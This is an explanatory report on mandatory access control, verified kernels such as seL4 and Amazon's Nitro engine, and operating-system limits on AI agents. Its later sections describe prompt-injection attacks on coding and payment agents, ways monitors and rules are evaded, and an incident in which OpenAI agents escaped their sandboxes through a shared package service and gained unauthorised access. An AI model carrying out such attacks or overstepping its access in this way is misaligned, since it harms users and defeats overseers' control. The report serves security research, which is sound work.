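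The history of the Mac and the iPhone suggests that existing software makes confinement harder to impose. Many Mac programs relied on being able to open any of the user's files, and confining them would have broken them. Apple therefore left sandboxing optional on the Mac at first, and in 2012 made it compulsory only for programs sold through its App Store. The iPhone had no such older programs. Its apps ran in isolation from the time Apple opened the phone to outside developers, who wrote their apps to work within those limits.

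Watson knows the framework well but has an interest in its success, and Apple does not publish the source code of its policy modules. Watson's account is most useful for showing what Apple chose to protect. The older systems mainly separated users with different clearances on a shared machine. Apple used similar mechanisms to protect a phone's owner from the apps on it, at a time when criminals had begun to make money from attacking such devices.

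### seL4 in cars, aircraft and drones

Android and Apple's operating systems show that mandatory access control can spread without high assurance, since both enforce their rules inside large, unverified kernels. The main example of a verified kernel in a consumer product is seL4 in NIO's electric cars. It first appeared in the ONVO L60 in 2024, and NIO has since added it to updated versions of other models, according to Heiser. NIO built its SkyOS system on seL4. Neither the company's sales figures nor Heiser's account includes a count of the cars that use the kernel.

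Other uses are more specialised. The company MEP has built seL4 into equipment for communication between aircraft and the ground. In a DARPA (formerly ARPA) program, engineers moved the software of easily hacked autonomous air and ground vehicles onto seL4 piece by piece. Professional attackers then failed to break into the rebuilt vehicles, according to *seL4 in Australia* (2020), an account by the kernel's developers. In 2021 DARPA invited hackers at the DEF CON conference to try to take over an seL4-based drone, and none succeeded. The 2020 account also mentions a communication device approved for military use up to the secret level, and a device for connecting networks of different classifications, which does much the same job as LOCK's mail guard.

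Small kernels without a code proof have spread much further. In an abstract for the 2026 seL4 Summit, a speaker from the German research institute Fraunhofer IESE put the number of cars with BlackBerry's QNX microkernel at over 275 million. The commercial kernel OKL4 reached phones in very large numbers because the chipmaker Qualcomm used it on its modem chips, which connect a phone to the mobile network. Open Kernel Labs, which sold OKL4, claimed more than a billion devices. OKL4 belongs to the same family of kernels as seL4 and came out of the same research community in Sydney, but seL4's proof does not apply to it.

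These figures weaken the idea that manufacturers reject kernels for being small. They also show that manufacturers did not need a code proof to buy a small kernel. Heiser points out that attackers have found critical flaws in QNX. Those flaws are a good security argument for a proof, but they have not kept QNX out of cars.

### What held seL4 back

*Fast, Secure, Adaptable* (Heiser, Velickovic and colleagues, 2025) reports that seL4 was still "not widely deployed" more than a decade after its verification, and that companies had apparently abandoned a number of projects a few years after starting them. It attributes this mainly to how little the kernel provides. Heiser calls seL4 "the assembly language" of operating systems. seL4 has no file system, networking or device drivers, and it leaves memory management to the programs above it. In a minimal system where one program sends a message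 to another, the developer's code has to manage about 50 kernel objects.

Few engineers know how to build a fast, well-organised system from such parts. Most of the successful products came from companies that worked closely with seL4's creators or hired several graduates of UNSW, where Heiser teaches. This supports the explanation, although companies willing to hire specialists were probably also more committed to their projects in other ways.

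Heiser argued in 2026 that ready-made operating systems had removed this barrier. Kry10 sells one for industrial and other embedded equipment. UNSW's free alternative, LionsOS, lets designers pick ready-made modules without having to handle capabilities directly. A second-year student wrote one of its network drivers. The seL4 Foundation runs its website on LionsOS, and companies have begun putting the system into products.

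Heiser leads the LionsOS work, and most of this evidence comes from people close to it. A product from a company with no ties to UNSW would be more convincing. LionsOS is also limited by its design, which suits equipment whose set of components is known in advance. In 2025 its developers were not yet aiming at cloud servers, smartphones or laptops. By the 2026 summit, members of the group were presenting a way to start and stop server programs while LionsOS was running, and a version that could run Windows in a virtual machine.

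Heiser also expects the group to finish verifying LionsOS in 2027. The team's past estimates give some reason for caution. In the 2020 account, seL4's developers expected to complete the proof of the kernel's new mechanism for controlling processor time early that year, but six years later Heiser expected it in 2027.

In another abstract for the seL4 Summit, Martin Dehnel-Wild, Kry10's chief scientist, agrees that the field largely created its remaining obstacles, but he lists different ones. He says researchers promised too much, built tools that were painful to use, and stayed in the laboratory when they should have been supporting customers. He too has a product to sell, but he is criticizing his own profession.

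Certification may be a separate obstacle. The organisers of a panel at the summit described a deadlock in which companies won't invest in verification without a market, the market won't grow until regulators require verification, and regulators won't require it until the tools are mature. This resembles the vicious circle that MacKenzie and Pottinger described for Orange Book systems. Existing rules could also penalise a verified product. June Andronick, who heads the seL4 Foundation, found that a draft European standard for operating systems did not mention formal verification, so the maker of a verified kernel would still have had to supply weaker evidence, such as a scan of the source code for memory errors. Andronick proposed three additions about verification, and the drafters accepted them. The law behind the standard, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, applies in full from December 2027,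 so it is too early to see any effect on sales.

A company with a lot of old software can also adopt seL4 in stages. DornerWorks, an engineering firm, is building a tool that runs a satellite's existing software in a virtual machine on seL4. Engineers can then move programs one at a time from the virtual machine into their own protected compartments, and the satellite has working software at every stage.

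### Verified hypervisors and near relatives

Amazon has taken the idea of running old software in virtual machines much further. Its cloud business rents out virtual machines, and a hypervisor, another name for a virtual machine monitor, separates customers who share a physical computer. Amazon's hypervisor also handled scheduling, device drivers and business rules, which made it too complicated to prove correct. According to Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation*, engineers moved the isolation work into a new, much smaller component called the Nitro Isolation Engine. The rest of the hypervisor lost its privileges and, as in the arrangement James Anderson proposed in 1972, must now go through the engine for any operation that touches a customer's data.

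Amazon's proof, which is about 330,000 lines long including the models it relies on, establishes that:

- the verified operations do exactly what their specification says;
- they never crash or access memory wrongly;
- one customer's machine cannot read or change another's private data.

For secrecy, Amazon used a form of Goguen and Meseguer's noninterference that makes exceptions for disclosures the specification allows. One consequence is that the engine clears memory before giving it to another customer.

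Amazon's statements about the scope of the proof differ. *Nitro Isolation Engine* (Mulligan, December 2025) said that Amazon had verified "all operations". *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* (Saidi, 2026), published when the engine became generally available, said that the proof covered the requests for starting, running and shutting down a virtual machine, and that Amazon would extend it to other major parts. The narrower description is safer to rely on. The proof assumes that the hardware and the Rust compiler are correct, whereas the seL4 team had removed the need to trust the compiler. Amazon's task was harder in one respect, because its processor has 192 cores and seL4's complete proof covers only one. Amazon used separate tools to prove that the locks coordinating the cores work correctly. At launch, outsiders could not yet inspect the engine's code and proofs, though Amazon planned to allow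 it.

The engine is always on in machines with Amazon's newest processor, Graviton5, and customers can run their existing software on them. When those machines went on sale in June, InfoQ (2026) reported that the database company ClickHouse got 36 percent better performance than on the previous generation without changing its code. The gain came from the new processor, not the proof. Customers who wanted a faster computer also got verified isolation, whereas Digital's VAX kernel would have made its buyers' computers slower.

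Amazon has not said how many customers use Graviton5. In January InfoQ (2026) reported that Graviton chips of all generations together made up over half of the new processor capacity Amazon was adding. Columbia Engineering (2021) announced a proof for SeKVM, a research hypervisor for cloud computing, five years before Amazon verified its own, but Amazon put its verified hypervisor into a large commercial service.

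Two other widely used systems are sometimes mentioned alongside seL4, but their proofs are much weaker, so their adoption is better evidence of demand for isolation than of demand for proof. Android's protected hypervisor, pKVM, can keep a virtual machine's data secret even from the phone's main Linux kernel. Researchers at the University of Cambridge have proved its memory allocator correct and have relied on testing for much of the rest. Huawei's HongMeng, a microkernel of about 90,000 lines, runs in the company's phones and cars, among other products. It is roughly nine times the size of seL4, and if its specification is larger in the same proportion, a full proof would take about 80 times as much effort as seL4's. Huawei has advertised its use of formal verification but has not published a code proof of the whole kernel.

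### Comparing the successes with the failures

The table lists the systems that reached wide use alongside some that did not. SELinux on servers belongs somewhere between the two groups, because nobody knows how many machines enforce it.

| System | Outcome | Who wrote the policy | Did old software run? | Did users see the control? | Who bore the cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SELinux on Android | On nearly all Android devices | Google and manufacturers | Yes, for apps | No | Google and manufacturers |
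| Apple's sandbox on the iPhone | On every iPhone since 2008 | Apple | There was almost none | Rarely | Apple and app developers |
| seL4 in NIO's cars | Mass-produced; number unknown | NIO | NIO controlled the software | No | NIO; public funds for much of the proof |
| Nitro Isolation Engine | On all Graviton5 machines | Amazon | Yes | No | Amazon |
| VAX security kernel | Cancelled | Digital set the rules; customers assigned levels | Yes, on older hardware | Yes | Digital |
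| Fedora's strict policy | Replaced within a year | NSA and Fedora | Often not | Yes | Fedora and its users |
| SELinux on servers | Widely shipped; often turned off | Distributors, with local changes | Usually | When it blocked something | Distributors and administrators |
| Abandoned seL4 projects | Never became products | The companies building on it | Only in a virtual machine | No | Those companies |

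Running old software was neither necessary nor sufficient for wide use. The iPhone succeeded with almost no old software to run, and the VAX kernel failed even though it ran Digital's standard operating systems. Hiding the control from users was not sufficient either, since the owners of the products in the abandoned seL4 projects would never have seen the kernel. Having a vendor write the policy was also not enough. Fedora supplied a complete policy in 2004, but that policy did not fit its users' varied machines.

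In all four successes, the company that wrote the policy also controlled the software or hardware around it, and could change one to suit the other. Google split up its media service, Apple relied on features of its own file system, and Amazon designed a processor and a hypervisor together. These companies also included the protection in a phone, a car or a rented computer that customers wanted for other reasons, which spread the cost over many sales. Honeywell had to recover the cost of SCOMP from fewer than 30 buyers who wanted it for its security.

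The most informative comparison is between Nitro and the VAX kernel, because both put a small, trusted layer underneath operating systems that customers already used. Digital's processor designers did not adopt the changes the kernel needed, which left it on aging machines, while Amazon introduced the Nitro engine on its newest processor. But Nitro also has a simpler policy to enforce, since it only has to keep customers apart, while the VAX kernel had to let information pass between classification levels in one direction. None of the four successes enforces military classifications, so the simpler policy may explain Nitro's success as much as Amazon's control over its hardware does.

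Four cases are too few to separate these causes. Every company was large, controlled its product, hid the mechanism and chose a policy of separation, so the table cannot show which of these mattered most or whether all of them were necessary. We also know about these cases because they succeeded. A manufacturer that tried a mandatory policy inside a product and dropped it before release would have had no reason to tell anyone.

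The wide use of SELinux on Android is also weak evidence that people accept such controls, because phone owners have no ordinary setting for turning it off. The manufacturers' policies suggest that people who must keep a control they find difficult leave it on and grant more access than they should. Testing whether owners would choose to keep a well-made policy would require a system on which they can install any software and easily switch enforcement off. SUSE's move to SELinux comes closest, but SUSE has not published how many machines kept enforcement on.

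## Experiments with operating-system limits on AI agents

Google could write a strict policy for Android's media service because its engineers knew what the service was supposed to do. An AI agent is harder to confine because the model chooses each action as it goes. The same agent may read a spreadsheet for one request and send an email for the next, and it may take different steps when given the same request twice. Researchers have nevertheless begun to build limits on agents into the operating system, mostly using mechanisms from earlier secure systems.

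### Why researchers want limits below the agent

A language model receives its instructions and its data as a single stream of text. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker puts text that looks like an instruction in an email or web page. If the model follows it, the agent does what the attacker wants with the user's permissions. This resembles the trick in which a customer gets a billing service to overwrite the accounts file, because in both cases a program uses its own authority on someone else's behalf.

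Models differ greatly in how often they follow an attacker's planted instructions. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested four models in an agent that runs shell commands, mostly by planting instructions in material the agent read. Without a defence, attacks succeeded in 97 percent of scenarios with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 but in only 8 percent with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The researchers wrote the attacks themselves and counted a scenario as a success if any of five attempts worked, so these rates don't estimate everyday risk. Better training evidently helps, but an attacker can keep trying. Filters that look for suspicious wording are also unreliable. The paper cites tests in which attackers replaced letters with digits, and some commercial filters missed up to 100 percent of the altered instructions,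 which the models could still read.

Another common defence is a guard program that inspects each of the agent's tool calls. Many guards run inside the agent's own process, and Son (2026) points out in *Governed MCP* that other code in that process can bypass them or change their results. In one attack on GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, hidden instructions made the agent edit a settings file so that it no longer asked the user to confirm commands, much as administrators use `setenforce 0` to stop SELinux from enforcing its policy. The agent then ran the attacker's command.

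A guard in a separate process can still miss what a permitted tool does. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that writes a script containing `git commit`, which records changes to a project, and runs the script later. A guard that monitors tool calls detects only that the agent ran a script. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes a more damaging case. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked for approval before many commands that could send data out, but not before `ping`, which checks whether another computer is reachable. Instructions hidden in a code file made the agent read secret keys and include them in the address it pinged, so the routine look-up of that address sent the keys to the attacker.

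An agent needs a system call to read a file or open a network connection, however its instructions are worded and whichever tool it uses. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* therefore recommends treating the model as an operating system treats any unknown program, and enforcing limits outside it. In 1972, James Anderson's panel proposed the same treatment for a malicious user's programs. It is much less clear what the rules for an agent should be.

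### One capability for each function

After running the seccomp and CHERI experiments with Hallett, Alhindi tried giving each agent only the capabilities its job required (*Taming AI Agents with seL4*, 2026). The example is a team of agents that pays a small firm's suppliers. One agent reads supplier email, one checks invoices against the firm's orders, one approves payments, one makes them, and a coordinator takes requests from the user. Each agent runs in its own seL4 compartment with separate memory, as does each tool, including the inbox, the firm's records and the bank.

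An agent starts with no access to anything outside its compartment. The designer then gives it capabilities for particular functions of particular tools. A tool call works as follows:

1. The agent's program sends the conversation to a language model on an outside server, and the model picks the next step.
2. If the model picks a tool function, the program tries to use its capability for that function.
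3. The kernel checks whether the compartment holds the capability, and refuses the call if it does not.
4. If the compartment holds it, the kernel delivers the request to the tool along with a number that identifies the caller, which the caller cannot alter.
5. The tool does the work and can record which agent asked for it.

An email that tells the email agent to pay someone has no direct effect, because that agent can only use the inbox. The approval agent can call the bank's approval function but not its payment function, and the payment agent has the opposite permissions, so neither can make a payment alone. Clark and Wilson described this separation of duties for businesses.

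Agents pass work to each other through memory that exactly two of them share, and each agent can write only to its own part. The designer fixes these connections before the system starts, so it is possible to work out in advance what the whole team can do. But the list of capabilities is 60,207 lines long, so a program has to read it.

Alhindi's program applies Meta's "Rule of Two", a guideline under which one agent may have any two of exposure to untrusted input, access to private data, and the power to change something or send something out, but should not have all three. The program draws an arrow from one agent to another wherever the first can pass text to the second. A team of agents breaks the rule if untrusted text and private data can both reach, along the arrows, an agent that can change something or send something out.

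Each of the five agents followed the rule on its own, but together they broke it. Text from an email could pass through the email and invoice agents to the coordinator, which could change suppliers' bank details. Alhindi tested this route with an email that contained a genuine invoice and a note asking any AI assistant to update the supplier's account number. The note reached the coordinator in 23 of 40 runs, and in seven of those the coordinator changed the account number. No money was lost, because the agents had already approved the invoice with the old account number, but the next payment would have gone to the attacker.

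Alhindi then replaced the email agent with a small parser, which contains no model and passes on only the invoice number, order number, total and supplier. In 40 more runs, no part of the note reached any agent. LOCK's mail guard had similarly forced every message through one checking program. The parser works here because an invoice has a few predictable fields. A team of agents that summarises customers' letters needs the full text, so its designer would have to remove something else, such as access to private data.

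The check also assumes that no new agents start while the system is running, which is one of the conditions under which Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman found safety decidable. Many real agents start helper agents while they work, so the analysis would have to account for each change.

### What the kernel stopped and what it let through

AgentDojo is a benchmark that gives an agent everyday tasks in a simulated world and plants an attacker's instructions in the output of the agent's tools. Alhindi used its banking and office-chat tasks, which made 249 combinations of a task and an attack, plus 37 tasks with no attack. The agent attempted each one three times with capabilities for every function and three times with capabilities for only the functions its task needed.

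| Result | Every function allowed | Only the task's functions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 48% | 7% |
| Tasks done under attack | 46% | 43% |
| Tasks done with no attack | 68% | 58% |
| Attacks that succeeded when a script replaced the model | 248 of 249 | 67 of 248 |

The drop from 68 to 58 percent is not statistically significant, but with only 37 tasks the experiment could easily have missed a real loss. The restrictions could plausibly have caused one, because the model still received the full list of functions. When it called a function outside the minimum set, the kernel refused the call and the task could fail.

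For the last row, a script controlled the agent and made every call the attack required. More than a quarter of those attacks succeeded, compared with 7 percent when the model controlled the agent. The model, OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, was small and already old, and it often failed to complete an attack. Of the 358 attacks that had succeeded with every function allowed, 90 failed under the tighter permissions even though the kernel had blocked nothing they needed. A more capable model might be harder to fool, but once fooled it would probably carry out the attack more reliably. The script's result is therefore the safer estimate of the share of attacks these limits fail to block.

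Every attack that got through used only functions the user's own task needed, and about half of them used `send_money`. Suppose a user asks the agent to pay a bill:

1. The task requires a payment, so the agent holds a capability for `send_money`.
2. Text planted in something the agent reads tells it to pay the attacker.
3. The agent calls `send_money` with the attacker's account as the recipient.
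4. The kernel checks whether this agent may call `send_money`, finds that it may, and lets the call through.

The capability controls access to the function but doesn't restrict the recipient or the amount. A finer rule could restrict them. CaMeL, a system that Alhindi discusses, records the origin of the values an agent handles, which allows a rule against paying anyone whose details originated in an email. But genuine bills also come from outside and name their own payees, so that rule would block some legitimate payments. The bank could instead pay only suppliers on an approved list, but in the earlier test the coordinator changed that list.

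The permissions in the experiment were close to ideal. Alhindi took them from AgentDojo's reference solutions, in which someone had already worked out how to do each task. An administrator who has to grant permissions before knowing what users will ask for would grant more. The seL4 build was a debugging version on emulated hardware, in a configuration the kernel's proofs do not cover. Its trusted parts also included device drivers, the tools and a program on an ordinary computer that relayed every conversation to the model.

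The experiment included no attacks on the kernel, so the fall from 48 to 7 percent measures the benefit of giving an agent few functions. A Linux mechanism that correctly refused the same calls should have produced much the same figure. Verification gives a reason to expect the kernel to keep refusing those calls even when an attacker looks for flaws in it, but AgentDojo does not test this.

### Rules that agents write for themselves

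ActPlane keeps Linux and has the agent do much of the policy writing. Zheng and colleagues first studied the rules developers already give coding agents. They collected 2,116 statements from the instruction files of 64 popular software projects. AI models sorted the statements, and people checked a sample of 100.

About 64 percent of the statements were policies, meaning that they required, forbade or set conditions on something the agent might do. Of these 1,361 policies, 83 percent concerned something visible to the computer system, and the rest covered matters such as explaining one's reasoning. Only 26 percent of the system-visible policies were self-contained, like "Never push to main directly", which forbids sending changes straight to a project's main version. Another 64 percent required knowledge of the project. For example, enforcing "Run the full test suite before committing" requires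 knowing which command runs the tests. The remaining 9 percent depended on the current task, such as whether the user had approved a change.

The kernel cannot enforce everything in that 83 percent. Many of the policies concern what is written inside files, such as coding style, and ActPlane leaves those to other tools. It targets the remaining 607 policies, 45 percent of the total. Some of these concern a single operation, and others concern the order of operations or where data goes.

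People who write security rules often fail to predict what a program will need, as the seccomp experiment showed. A coding agent has usually read the project already, so Zheng and colleagues had one translate the policies into ActPlane's rule language. The agent wrote rules that compiled for all 607 policies, at about three cents each. A rule that compiles can still block the wrong thing, and in later tests some rules were too broad and others too narrow.

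To enforce the rule about running tests, ActPlane does the following:

1. The agent writes a rule that stops `git commit` unless the test command has finished successfully since the last change to the source code.
2. ActPlane loads the rule into the Linux kernel through eBPF, a facility for running small, checked programs inside the kernel.
3. The kernel labels the agent's process and every process that descends from it, including those started by scripts.
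4. If a source file changes, any earlier test result no longer counts.
5. If a labelled process tries to commit without a newer successful test, the kernel kills it, and ActPlane tells the agent to run the tests first.

Labels can also follow data. A process that reads a file of passwords picks up a label and passes it to whatever it writes, and a rule can stop any process with that label from connecting to the network. Labels normally remain for the whole session, so restrictions build up, much as classifications did on ADEPT-50. The suggested workaround is to start a new process without those labels.

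An agent that can write rules might also try to delete them, especially after reading injected text. ActPlane prevents this by distinguishing rules loaded before the agent starts from those added later. A privileged program first loads the enforcement engine and the rules set by the user or organisation, and the agent has no permission to change either. The rules in force for an agent are then:

policy(agent) = policy(parent) + the agent's own rules

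The agent can only add to the rules and labels it inherits. A checker inside the kernel examines each addition and rejects it if it would remove or alter an inherited rule or label. If an inherited rule forbids commits unless some condition holds, the checker also stops the agent from creating a label that makes the condition appear to be met. Any helper agents the agent starts inherit the same rules.

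Injected text can therefore leave an agent with no rules of its own, but the inherited rules stay in force. Kashyap and colleagues still count this as a weakness, because protection against injection depends entirely on the rules someone loaded beforehand. An agent can also evade a rule about the program `git` by writing its own equivalent. The new program's file and network operations would still go through the kernel, but only a rule about those operations would stop the program. A flaw anywhere in the Linux kernel could also defeat ActPlane, as it could SELinux.

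Zheng and colleagues tested 38 rules on 190 coding sessions, with an AI model judging the outcomes. ActPlane led to the right outcome in 76 percent of sessions, compared with 45 to 49 percent for three systems that inspect tool calls. Most of the difference came from violations hidden in scripts or other programs. A version of ActPlane that blocked actions without explaining why reached 54 percent. It detected almost as many violations, but the agent then complied in only 31 percent of those cases, compared with 98 percent when it received an explanation. Agents seem to have similar trouble with unexplained refusals to the openSUSE user whose error log wrongly blamed file permissions. However, ActPlane with explanations disrupted 18 of 76 legitimate sessions, while the version without them disrupted one, presumably because agents followed mistaken warnings as readily as correct ones.

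In a separate safety test, an agent was given 361 workplace tasks, each requiring an action with a harmful side effect, such as sending out login details or wiping a system's settings. Without ActPlane, the agent behaved unsafely in 106 of them. ActPlane stopped 78 of those, or 74 percent, using rules that another AI agent had written from the task description before work began. It also intervened in 16 percent of the tasks that would have been safe without it. The 28 harmful actions it missed included offensive or damaging messages and changes made inside online services.

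In this test, the danger was in the user's own request, where the agent writing the rules could find it. In a prompt injection, the user's request is innocent and the harmful instructions arrive later, so ActPlane might do much worse than 74 percent.

Speed is unlikely to be the obstacle it was for KVM/370. Replaying an agent's work took 1.9 percent longer with ActPlane, and compiling the Linux kernel, a much heavier job, took up to 8.4 percent longer. No rule was triggered in these measurements, so they don't include the time an agent loses when ActPlane stops it.

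### A model's judgement inside the kernel

Some harmful behaviour is hard to describe in fixed rules. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) points out that reading a database and sending an email may each be harmless, while doing one after the other may leak confidential data. Ordinary access control usually ignores what the agent did earlier. Labels like ActPlane's can catch some of these sequences. But *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) notes that malicious instructions in a tool's reply are well-formed data and break no rule about system calls. Several researchers have therefore proposed letting a language model help decide which actions to allow.

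Son built an experimental operating system whose kernel runs a language model with seven billion parameters. When an agent calls a tool, the kernel first applies fixed checks, such as whether the agent may use that tool. The model then classifies the call as safe or dangerous. The kernel refuses the call if the model's confidence that it is dangerous exceeds 90 percent. It allows the call but logs a warning if that confidence is between 70 and 90 percent.

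On a test set that Son wrote, the system let through 7 of 37 dangerous calls and blocked 9 of 64 harmless ones. With the model turned off, the fixed checks let through 27 of the dangerous calls. One call that the model wrongly allowed renamed every file in a website's directory, which hid the site's contents but looked like routine file maintenance. Son also reports that six system calls that reach protected resources did not yet pass through the check, so the design does not meet Anderson's requirement that every access be checked.

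Kashyap and colleagues' system, Argus, consults a model only when fixed rules do not determine whether to allow an operation. It captures the request the user typed and identifies the files and network addresses the request mentions. It allows operations on those, along with routine ones such as editing files in the agent's working folder. If the agent tries to send data elsewhere or change other files, Argus pauses the operation while a small model judges whether it fits the request. If the model judges that it does not, Argus kills only the offending process and lets the agent continue, but it ends the session after ten interventions.

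Argus reduced successful attacks from 97 to 39 percent of scenarios with GPT-5.1, and from 8 percent to zero with Claude Opus 4.7. It was least effective when an attack used the same operations as the legitimate work, such as web requests. The agents completed nearly as many tasks as without Argus. The share of harmless runs that triggered false alarms ranged from zero with two models to 28 percent with Z.ai's GLM-5.2.

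The main objection to these designs is that they are less predictable than a reference monitor. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) notes that if a monitor refuses 99 percent of forbidden requests, an attacker can exploit the other 1 percent. If each attempt independently has a 1 percent chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). A limit of ten attempts, like Argus's, would reduce that to about 10 percent per session. Attackers can improve these odds by searching for wording that the model misjudges.

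*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* adds that nobody can prove such a model enforces the intended policy, because there is no precise statement of what the model should allow in each situation. Anderson required the checking mechanism to be small enough to analyze completely, and a model with billions of parameters is too large for that.

This objection applies more strongly to Argus than to Son's system. Son's model can only refuse calls that the fixed checks have accepted, so its mistakes never give an agent more access than those checks allow. Argus's model can approve operations that no fixed rule has authorised, although each approval covers a single operation. Son's system keeps this advantage only if administrators make the fixed rules as strict as they would without the model.

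Two other proposals try to limit how much depends on a model. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) keeps models outside the trusted computing base and has deterministic code make every access decision. It acknowledges that some policies, such as those about sensitive data, may still rely on a classifier, in which case the code enforces the classifier's answer even if it is wrong. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) tries to give sound guarantees even when individual checks sometimes fail. It has to assume that an attacker cannot change the probabilities of failure, but text written to mislead a classifier is an attempt to change them.

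### The case for proven limits

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argue in *Provably safe systems* (2023) that control over highly capable AI should rest on proof. In Alhindi's summary of the argument, testing a limit against known attacks is weak evidence that it will stop the attacks a more capable model may find. Anderson made nearly the same point about human attackers in 1972. Alhindi presents seL4 as one of the few systems with proofs of this kind. In its verified configurations, the kernel's limits hold however clever the confined program is.

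*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* discusses the objection that a sufficiently capable agent will find a weakness in any system-level limit. This concern became more than hypothetical in July 2026, when OpenAI was evaluating several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), OpenAI had intentionally reduced the models' safeguards for the evaluation. With no outside attacker directing them, the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

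The agents ran in separate sandboxes without direct access to the internet, but they shared a service that supplied software packages. They got that service to make outside connections for them. They also used it to pass messages between sandboxes, somewhat as the two programs in the covert-channel example communicated through a file lock.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* replies that the incident shows that this limit was badly built, not that limits are useless. The package service gave the agents more access than they needed, and the network rules did not cover requests that went through it. If someone removes a permission from a fixed policy and the enforcement works, everything the policy previously blocked stays blocked, which is an advantage that training a model lacks.

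This is a reasonable defence of system-level limits, but a weaker argument for formal proof. A verified kernel under each sandbox would not by itself have prevented the escape, because the designers had deliberately let the agents use the package service. An analysis like Alhindi's might have exposed the route in advance if it had covered the service and its capabilities. A more capable attacker is also more likely to find ways to break the proof's assumptions about hardware. The `send_money` attacks would have succeeded even with a perfect proof. To rule them out, someone would have to state precisely which payments the user wants. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists as an open research problem how to translate such wishes into enforceable rules and give evidence that the translation is right.

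### What benchmarks leave out

The researchers installed the limits and kept them on in all these experiments. Benchmarks can measure how many attacks a system stops, but they can't measure whether anyone will choose to run it.

The systems that are easiest to install offer the weakest assurance. ActPlane and Argus work with existing agents on Linux. A company would have to rebuild its agents to use Alhindi's design, because most agent frameworks cannot run in an seL4 compartment. Alhindi wrote the tools as small C programs and the agents in a reduced version of Python. Alhindi acknowledges that few capability systems have spread widely, probably in part because they are hard to use.

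Companies that want to write policies also have no stable platform to write them for. In *Towards an Agent Operating System*, Steinder and Franke (2026), both at IBM, count dozens of competing frameworks and protocols, with no agreement on what the platform beneath an agent should guarantee. They point out that one framework's tools cannot audit an authorization policy written for another. They compare this with the early years of Unix and cloud computing, which each took about a decade to settle on common standards. Rules about system calls avoid part of the problem because they apply under any framework, unlike a rule about who may approve an invoice.

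False alarms like those of ActPlane and Argus also matter more outside the laboratory, because an administrator with work to finish may turn the system off after a few of them. None of the experiments let people turn the system off and counted how many did.

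## How limits on AI agents are used, sold and required

Coding agents edit a developer's files and run commands on the developer's computer. Their users can switch the limits off, so the companies that sell these agents have some of the evidence that the experiments lacked. Most published figures come from Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, and OpenAI, which makes Codex. Both products use two kinds of limit. A permission prompt stops the agent and asks the user to approve an action. A sandbox uses the operating system to confine the agent's commands to certain files and network addresses, so the agent can run them without asking.

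### What coding agents ship with

*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examined the source code of eleven agents and found that they vary widely in how much protection they include. Mini-SWE-Agent, a research agent of about 100 lines of code, limits only its cost and number of steps. Codex has rules about commands, a model that reviews requests, and an operating-system sandbox for three platforms.

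Claude Code and Codex have similar sandboxes but opposite defaults. The table is based on Anthropic's documentation as of October 2026 and OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* as of June.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox on by default | No | Yes |
| Where commands can write | Working directory, a temporary directory and any the user adds | Workspace and temporary directories, except Codex's own settings and Git's records |
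| Network access | Each new domain needs approval | Off unless the user enables it |
| Native Windows | No sandbox | Has a sandbox |
| Ways out | Settings, or an approved retry outside the sandbox | One command-line flag, or an approved request to leave the sandbox |

The Codex flag is called `--dangerously-bypass-approvals-and-sandbox`, or `--yolo` for short, and removes both kinds of limit at once.

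Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands. The agent's built-in tools for reading and editing files follow separate permission rules, and add-on tool servers run with the user's full access. If the sandbox cannot start because a required package is missing, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox. An administrator can configure Claude Code not to start in that case.

When a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude may ask to retry it outside. A rule that already allows the command also approves the retry. If a user working with manual approvals has allowed every command that begins with `python` to avoid repeated prompts, Claude can rerun any failed Python script outside the sandbox without asking. Administrators can turn these retries off.

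Two code editors with built-in agents also use sandboxes. Zed confines its agent's terminal and web-fetching tools by default. Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing* describes a sandbox in which commands run automatically but without network access. Users can instead choose to approve every action themselves.

### Approving almost everything

Users approved about 93 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, and 97 percent by August 2026, according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are routine, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Users rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude proposed, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests, so they did object when they had something substantial to read.

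Anthropic also tested attention directly in a coding study, hiring 1,053 professional testers without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

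The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, with none of their own code or data to lose, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also used the result to justify a change to its product. Still, the fall during a session fits the long-standing research finding that people notice security warnings less the more of them they see.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*. How closely people checked an action depended on how much they trusted the agent, how important the task was and how much time they had. Salerno and colleagues advise designers not to treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, because people may approve only out of fatigue.

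Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Policies that the participants wrote themselves in advance blocked fewer of the agent's excessive actions than either individual approvals or automatic review by a model.

By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active Claude Code command-line users had avoided some permission prompts by writing a rule that let certain shell commands run without asking. Anthropic reports that 5 percent allowed every command and another 43 percent allowed any command for an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. Anthropic does not make clear whether these are shares of all active users or only of those with rules, so the share of active users with an almost unlimited rule was either about a quarter or about half.

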